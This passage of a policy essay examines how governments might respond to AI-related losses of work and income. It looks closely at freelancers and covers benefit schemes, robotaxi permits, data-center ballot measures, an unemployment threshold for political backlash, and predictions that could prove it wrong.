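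The British government also plans a new Unemployment Insurance, which would pay people who have contributed enough, regardless of their household's income. It would pay more than the benefits it replaces, for a limited time. Asked how it would affect low-income self-employed workers, the minister Stephen Timms said on November 27, 2026, that the government had not yet made its decisions and would publish its analysis of the effects on the self-employed later (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

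The new insurance could even leave some freelancers worse off. It would replace a sickness benefit that self-employed people can qualify for through their contributions. Those contributions usually do not count toward the existing benefit for jobseekers. If the government applied the same rule to the new insurance, freelancers would lose their protection against illness without gaining any against lost work.

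The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states had until December 2, 2026 to put into national law, makes it easier for people who work through digital platforms to show that they are really employees. It also gives even the truly self-employed some rights when software manages their work. If a website suspends a freelance translator's account, for example, a human must make the decision and she can ask for the reasons. But the directive gives her no right to compensation if her account stays open and clients send her less work.

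### Should governments wait for proof?

Those who want governments to wait argue that nobody has yet shown large job losses from AI. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that usually favors light regulation, cites a Yale study that found no meaningful link between an industry's exposure to AI and its layoffs through August 2025. It also cites a January 2026 survey that found slightly higher wages in exposed occupations and no detectable drop in job openings. The center accepts that young workers in some fields have lost ground but thinks the damage may be temporary.

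Economists also disagree widely about how much AI will affect the economy. One estimate in the think tank's review is that AI will raise productivity by less than 1 percent over a decade, and another is that it will add 7 percent to the world's annual output. With that much uncertainty, new rules could do lasting harm by addressing the wrong problem. The think tank therefore recommends "strategic forbearance", which means enforcing existing law and updating old rules but adding few new ones.

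This is a sensible argument against broad limits on AI, but most of its evidence is about employees. Figures on layoffs and job openings would look the same whether or not clients had stopped hiring freelance copyeditors. The think tank also mentions that translators earned 16 percent more per minute when they used more advanced AI models, but that reflects how fast they worked, not how much work clients gave them. A translator who earns 16 percent more per minute but works half as many minutes earns 42 percent less overall. Governments that wait for proof may never get it if they don't measure freelancers' work.

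Hall argues that because nobody yet knows what the losses will be, AI companies should concentrate on supplying data about displacement and designing aid that starts automatically when losses reach a set level. He also doubts that a settlement designed by the companies would last, since the people affected would not have helped negotiate it.

The case for acting early is that a working program takes a long time to build. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), an Equitable Growth paper, argues that uncertainty about the losses does not justify failing to help workers now. The Economic Policy Institute agrees and wants stronger support after any job loss, which would be useful even if AI displaced few people. Jason Goldman, a former White House official who supports Kelly's bill, says that when he built internet platforms, policy came years after the consequences.

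Pandemic aid for the self-employed suffered from delays and fraud, partly because states had to build the system during the emergency. A state that already had a way to check freelancers' tax returns could have avoided some of both.

Acting early can also go wrong. Hall writes that no major American economic policy in the modern era came before the disruption it was meant to address. Trade Adjustment Assistance is at least a partial exception, because Congress created it alongside new tariff cuts. But it paid nobody for its first seven years.

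That failure came from making workers prove why they had lost work. The jobseeker allowance would not require such proof, and it would cost less if AI took little work. If 2 percent of America's 16.5 million self-employed workers claimed the full $6,500 in a year, the payments would total about $2.1 billion. The new test of employee status is riskier to adopt early, because publishers would immediately start paying tax on freelancers and might drop some of them, even if AI never took the rest of their work.

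## Which AI labor impacts are likely to bring policy action?

Bills to help people who lose work to AI have made little progress, but governments have acted quickly on some other effects of AI. In 2026, ride-hailing drivers helped keep driverless taxis out of Massachusetts, and dozens of towns voted to restrict data centers. Most of the drivers are independent contractors, so contractors can influence policy.

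The groups that have won or failed to win help suggest six questions about any loss of work:

1. Did it happen on a known date?
2. Does it fall on one place, whose politicians have to answer for it?
3. Does an organization already speak for the people who lose?
4. Do most people accept the same explanation for it?
5. Does an official statistic move when it happens?
6. Is there a program, permit or legal right that someone can use at once?

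The ratings in this table are inferences, not measurements.

| Case | Date | Place | Organization | Accepted cause | Statistic | Program or right | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large employer's layoffs | Yes | Partly | Rarely | Partly | Partly | Yes | Attention, reporting rules, existing benefits |
| A call-center town | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Partly | Yes, locally | Yes | Attention, perhaps a bill, existing benefits |
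| Robotaxis replacing drivers | Yes | Yes | In some states | Yes | No | Yes | Laws that delay or limit the cars |
| Fewer entry-level hires | No | No | No | Disputed | Yes | No | Attention and training bills |
| Falling rates for translators and illustrators | No | No | Weak | Partly | No | Rarely | Little attention |
| Contractors dropped by technology firms | Sometimes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Only for agency employees | Brief attention |

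The questions are not equally important, so adding up the yeses would be a mistake. An ordinary mass layoff gets a yes on most of them, yet the Cleveland Fed economists found that it brought a county only the benefits that existing law already provided. The sixth question may therefore matter most. The questions are also based on groups whose outcomes were already known, so they are bound to fit those groups and still need to be tested on future cases.

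### Layoffs, call centers and first jobs

Announced layoffs get attention because they come with a number and a date. Block, a financial technology company, announced it would lay off about 40 percent of its staff in a restructuring around AI, and its shares rose by about 20 percent, according to *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, a report by Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University. Meta planned to begin 8,000 layoffs on May 20, 2026, as Saunders notes. By June, AI had eliminated more than 115,000 jobs that year, according to News Times' *AI job loss scare looms over American politics* (2026).

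The cause of such cuts is less certain than their size. Investors who bought Block's shares gave other companies a reason to credit AI for their own layoffs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said some firms exaggerate AI's role in layoffs they would have made anyway. Even if AI caused all 115,000 job losses, they equal about 0.07 percent of the roughly 170 million people in the labor force.

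Unions can win rules on how employers use AI. On September 30, 2026, California's governor signed several bills to protect workers from it, including some that limit its use in patient care and in firing people. Unions got only part of what they had asked for, as the title of CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026) indicates. Laws like these are probably easier to pass than compensation because they need no new benefit program. But a limit on firing doesn't help a freelancer whose client stops sending work.

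A call-center closing would concentrate job losses in one place. Customer service representatives are among the occupations most exposed to AI in Anthropic's usage data, along with programmers and data entry keyers, according to Free Systems. If a call center with 600 employees closed in a county with a labor force of 20,000, the county's unemployment rate could rise by as much as 3 percentage points, while the national rate would not visibly change. The employees could claim unemployment insurance, and if the call center had been central to the local economy, the closing might also shift votes.

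Some of them might also belong to the Communications Workers of America, which has already negotiated safeguards on AI tools. But if the company also moved some of the calls abroad at the same time, people might blame offshoring instead of AI. A member of Congress would probably visit and might introduce a bill. Judging by other layoffs, new money would be unlikely.

When companies hire fewer beginners, no one receives a layoff notice, but unemployment statistics can still draw attention. Recent graduates used to have a lower unemployment rate than other workers and now have a slightly higher one. This doesn't establish that AI is the cause, because the two rates crossed in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT, as Andy Hall points out in his Free Systems essay. Graduates looking for a first job have no union and usually no right to unemployment benefits. But their parents live in every congressional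 district, and Hall thinks some of them may vote differently because their children are struggling to find work.

### Falling rates and dropped contractors

Translators and illustrators do worst on the six questions. Clients posted fewer translation jobs on Upwork in 2025, but no official statistics track what these freelancers charge. Their professional associations cannot safely bargain over rates. Copyright helps only some illustrators, and rules that require a human to check translations help only a few translators.

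A forecast might draw attention to freelancers before any statistic does. Digital Planet estimates that AI threatens 57 percent of writers' and authors' jobs and 55 percent of web and digital interface designers' jobs over the next two to five years. These projections leave out any new jobs AI creates. They also don't show who should pay a writer or how much, which a law would have to settle.

When technology firms drop contractors, those employed by an agency may get unemployment benefits and perhaps a WARN notice, but self-employed programmers get neither. A company could announce 1,000 layoffs without mentioning another 1,000 contractors it had stopped using, and those contractors would probably get attention only if a reporter found them.

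### Why drivers have done better

Politicians have acted on robotaxis (self-driving taxis) before most drivers lost any work to them. At the end of 2025, the world had only about 8,000 commercial robotaxis, in roughly 20 cities, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026). The Service Employees International Union, which opposes robotaxis, estimates that each one replaces about four jobs (Shepherd, 2026, *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*). Even by that estimate, the worldwide fleet would have replaced only about 32,000 jobs.

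The drivers' clearest success came in Massachusetts. The governor's office had planned to legalize driverless ride-hailing as part of an economic development bill, but dropped the provision after union leaders objected. Wilkins (2026) reports this in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, citing the *Boston Globe*. The App Drivers Union, one of the objectors, represents more than 70,000 gig workers in Massachusetts, which has given ride-hailing drivers the right to bargain.

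New York's governor also abandoned a push to admit Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. Uber reported $10.3 million in lobbying spending in New York in the first half of 2026, compared with Waymo's $1.1 million (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying*). But $9.1 million of Uber's money went to a group campaigning for changes to car insurance law, so these figures are not evidence that Uber kept Waymo out. In Illinois, a bill to allow a small robotaxi trial was still in committee in mid-November.

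Drivers don't always win. The mayor of Minneapolis vetoed a city council rule that would have required a human monitor in driverless vehicles. In October 2026 the council failed to override him on a 7–5 vote, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. Supporters of the rule told MPR News they would try again (*Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026).

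The drivers' main advantage is that robotaxi companies often need permission to operate. In Massachusetts and New York, drivers could win if politicians did nothing, which is much easier than persuading them to pass a new law. The status quo bias that Fernandez and Rodrik describe therefore helps drivers, but it hurts copyeditors, whose clients never needed a permit to use ChatGPT. The cause of drivers' lost work is also hard to dispute when passengers ride in cars with no driver.

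Drivers also have allies with their own reasons to help. *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026) attributes Uber's support to its rivalry with Waymo. *After Uber Destroyed Taxi Cabs, Drivers Now Face the Existential Threat* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that transit workers and Teamsters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, joined the drivers in asking the city to protect their jobs.

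Legislators can also allow a technology with conditions. In *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*, Rogers (2026) describes a Washington, D.C., bill that would allow robotaxis but limit each company to 200 vehicles and give ride-hailing drivers the right to organize. This resembles Kennedy's bargain, which paired tariff cuts with aid for workers, except that drivers would get bargaining rights instead of money.

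Drivers lose much of this advantage once robotaxis arrive. Waymo came to Atlanta in the summer of 2025, and a drivers' union there says its members now have fewer fares, longer waits and lower pay (Landymore 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*). The union may be right, but more drivers or fewer passengers could also have lowered pay. None of the measures described here would compensate Atlanta drivers for fares they have already lost.

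London could show whether drivers' organization matters more than their numbers in winning protection. Robotaxis arrived there in September 2026, when the city had nearly 15,000 black-cab drivers and 105,000 private-hire drivers, according to The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026). Black-cab drivers have a much older trade association and licenses that take years to earn. If they win protection that private-hire drivers don't, the size of each group alone cannot explain the difference.

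### Why towns can stop a data center

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They voted against data centers in all but one, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Some Ohio towns banned all data centers, while others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. One Wisconsin community will now require voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million.

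Many of the results were lopsided. In at least five Ohio towns, data center restrictions won about 70 percent of the vote or more, according to an organizer quoted in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

Job losses had little to do with voters' rejection of data centers. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. Other voters worried about noise, water and land. Saunders reports that the writer Matthew Yglesias thinks any large construction project would face the same local opposition. Saunders is not fully convinced, but if Yglesias is right, the votes are weak evidence of public anger at AI. They are still good evidence of what people can do when a project burdens their own town and they have a legal way to refuse it.

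Voters can block a data center through a land-use vote more easily than they can change labor policy. Local governments already control zoning, so voters do not have to create an agency or decide who qualifies for help. A ban requires no new tax, although the town may give up future revenue from the data center. Supporters of a ban need a majority in only one town, where everyone lives fairly near the site. They can also vote before construction starts, when a ban would leave things as they are.

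A town can do little to help a freelance copyeditor who loses clients to AI. It cannot change unemployment insurance, and most of those clients probably live somewhere else. Even if every voter in town sympathized with her, no local ballot measure could restore her income.

The votes also show that well-funded companies can lose. Groups linked to AI investors spent millions of dollars on the 2026 elections, and Ruddock thinks they achieved little. Olson's argument explains why companies can easily pay for a campaign, but the campaign may not persuade anyone.

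Anger about data centers could still lead legislators to raise money that they might use for workers. James Talarico, elected to the Senate from Texas in November, has called for the state to end its sales tax exemption for data centers, which an advocacy group says has a projected cost of close to $3.3 billion. But schools and households with high electricity bills would also want the money, and they represent more voters than freelancers do.

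### Hall's two-point threshold

Hall thinks a backlash over jobs will begin only when the unemployment rate rises by at least 2 percentage points and, at the same time, the public hears a clear story that AI is to blame. He uses "backlash" to mean demands for specific, punitive policies, not just dislike of AI.

Hall bases his number on recent estimates, which suggest that the president's party loses about 1 point of its vote share when unemployment rises by 1 percentage point. With a 2-point rise, the party would lose about 2 points, which Hall says would have been enough to defeat Donald Trump in 2024. Politicians would have a strong reason to respond to a threat of that size.

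Hall calls the number arbitrary and says he is speculating. He also points out that the estimates come from periods when unemployment rose as the economy weakened. If AI makes the economy grow while people lose their jobs, voters might react less because others are doing well, or more because they feel shut out. The Cleveland Fed study implies a smaller effect, less than half a point of vote share per point of local unemployment. But comparisons between counties miss any reaction to the national economy that all counties share.

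A 2-point rise from October's 4.1 percent would bring unemployment to 6.1 percent and put about 3.4 million more people out of work. Hall cites a survey in which economists expected unemployment of only 6 percent in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly, which is just below his threshold. Digital Planet's middle estimate is that AI threatens 9.3 million jobs, within a range of 2.7 to 19.5 million. If everyone in those jobs became unemployed at once, the unemployment rate would rise by 1.6 to 11.5 points, or by less if some of them found other work.

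Drastic proposals have already appeared without such a rise in unemployment. On June 1, 2026, less than three weeks after Hall's essay, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on AI companies' stock, payable in shares to a public fund. This does not refute Hall, because one senator's proposal is not a mass movement. Hall would be wrong if Congress passed a punitive national law on AI and jobs while unemployment stayed near its present level. He would also be wrong if unemployment rose above 6.1 percent, most people blamed AI, and neither party took up drastic demands.

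Saunders adds that the threshold matters only if someone can measure the rise and credibly attribute it to AI. AI companies hold most of the data on how people use their products, and they choose what to publish. But companies that blame AI for their layoffs are also already supplying Hall's clear story, whether or not they are right.

### A large loss that unemployment would not show

Freelancers could lose a lot of income without bringing the economy any closer to Hall's threshold. Suppose all 11.9 million independent contractors had equal incomes and each lost 29 percent. Their combined loss would equal the entire income of 3.4 million of them. Unemployment would not rise if they all kept some work, but it would rise by 2 points if 3.4 million of them lost all their work and looked for jobs.

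Contractors are unlikely to lose enough work to raise unemployment by 2 points, because many of them do physical work. Those in arts and media are too few to raise it that much, even if they all lost all their work. So if Hall is right, freelancers' losses can become part of a national backlash only after employees lose their jobs too.

### Exposed cities and swing states

Freelancers' losses could matter more if they fall in politically important places. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) combines Anthropic's data on Claude use with each county's mix of occupations. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, including New York County, San Francisco and Santa Clara County. In those 62, 14 to 19 percent of workers are in occupations where people already use AI more to automate tasks than to assist with them.

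News Times reports that the study found more political anxiety in counties exposed to AI, but the study measured only occupations and votes, so the anxiety is an inference. Muro and colleagues warn that exposure does not mean imminent job losses and that education explains much of the Democratic vote.

Opinions show some signs of beginning to divide by party. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) found no clear difference through 2025 in how likely Democrats and Republicans thought they were to lose their jobs to AI, but a gap of 4.2 percentage points by early 2026.

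Freelancers clustered in New York or San Francisco would have sympathetic representatives but little power to change a presidential election, since Democrats usually win those places anyway. Exposed workers in closely divided states could have more influence. Arizona and Georgia are among the 15 most exposed states, though Nevada ranks last. Research by Bhaskar Chakravorti, chair of Digital Planet, also points to the suburbs of Philadelphia, Atlanta, Phoenix and Detroit (Fortune, 2026).

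Most of the exposed workers in these suburbs are employees, so politicians could respond with better unemployment insurance and still leave freelancers out. If geographic clustering helps freelancers, members of Congress from exposed swing districts should sponsor aid for the self-employed more often than members of the same party from less exposed swing districts. If they don't, clustering probably does little for freelancers.

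### When laid-off employees start freelancing

Employees who lose their jobs to AI may become freelancers, which would spread the loss to people who already work for themselves. Suppose 100 freelance designers share $5 million of work a year and 20 laid-off designers join them. If the amount of work stays the same, average income falls 17 percent, from $50,000 to about $41,700. All 120 designers count as employed, so the unemployment rate does not reflect the layoffs.

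Gig work can hide job losses only while there is enough of it to share. In The Straits Times' *Automation is coming for the gig economy* (2026), the columnist Sarah O'Connor describes gig platforms as a safety net for people who have lost ordinary jobs, and says 2026 has been a hard year for Fiverr and Upwork. Driving is also a safety net. Nearly 57,000 of Singapore's 71,000 regular platform workers drove taxis or private-hire cars in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *The jobs Singapore needs after the driverless revolution* (2026). Uber has warned that robotaxis could mean less work for people who rely on this safety net, The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026) reports.

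If freelance work and driving both shrink, fewer laid-off employees will be able to fall back on them, and more will be counted as unemployed. Freelancers' losses would then indirectly bring Hall's threshold closer. This prediction would be wrong if exposed occupations had several years of layoffs without a rise in self-employment, or if self-employment in them rose without lowering freelancers' incomes.

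### Lost tax revenue

A government might also notice lost income through its own budget. If a million freelancers each lost 15 percent of a $49,000 income, their combined loss would be about $7.4 billion. The federal government would lose about $1 billion in self-employment tax and perhaps another $1 billion in income tax. That is small relative to the more than $5 trillion it collects each year, and it would recover part of the loss by taxing the clients' higher profits.

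Freelancers' losses alone are unlikely to alarm a finance ministry, but losses across the whole workforce could. Digital Planet estimates that AI could eliminate between $200 billion and $1.5 trillion a year in wages and salaries, before counting any new jobs. The conclusion about freelancers would be wrong if a budget office named falling self-employment income as a main cause of a shortfall and legislators responded with aid.

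### What would prove the predictions wrong

The predictions for the six cases run to the end of 2028.

| Case | What would refute the prediction |
|---|---|
| A large employer's layoffs | Congress or a state pays laid-off workers extra because AI replaced them |
| A call-center town | The town's workers receive new public money that workers in similar closings did not |
| Robotaxis replacing drivers | A state compensates drivers for lost fares, or robotaxis enter Massachusetts, New York and Illinois with no concessions to drivers |
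| Fewer entry-level hires | Congress creates a cash benefit for graduates who cannot find a first job, without a rise in overall unemployment |
| Falling rates for translators and illustrators | A government pays them for lower rates while their losses remain gradual and no official series records them |
| Contractors dropped by technology firms | A law gives self-employed contractors notice or severance after such cuts |

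A general program such as Wyden's jobseeker allowance would be consistent with the prediction about translators, because it would help them without singling out their losses. It would show that freelancers can benefit from a law prompted by other people's problems, as they did in 2020.
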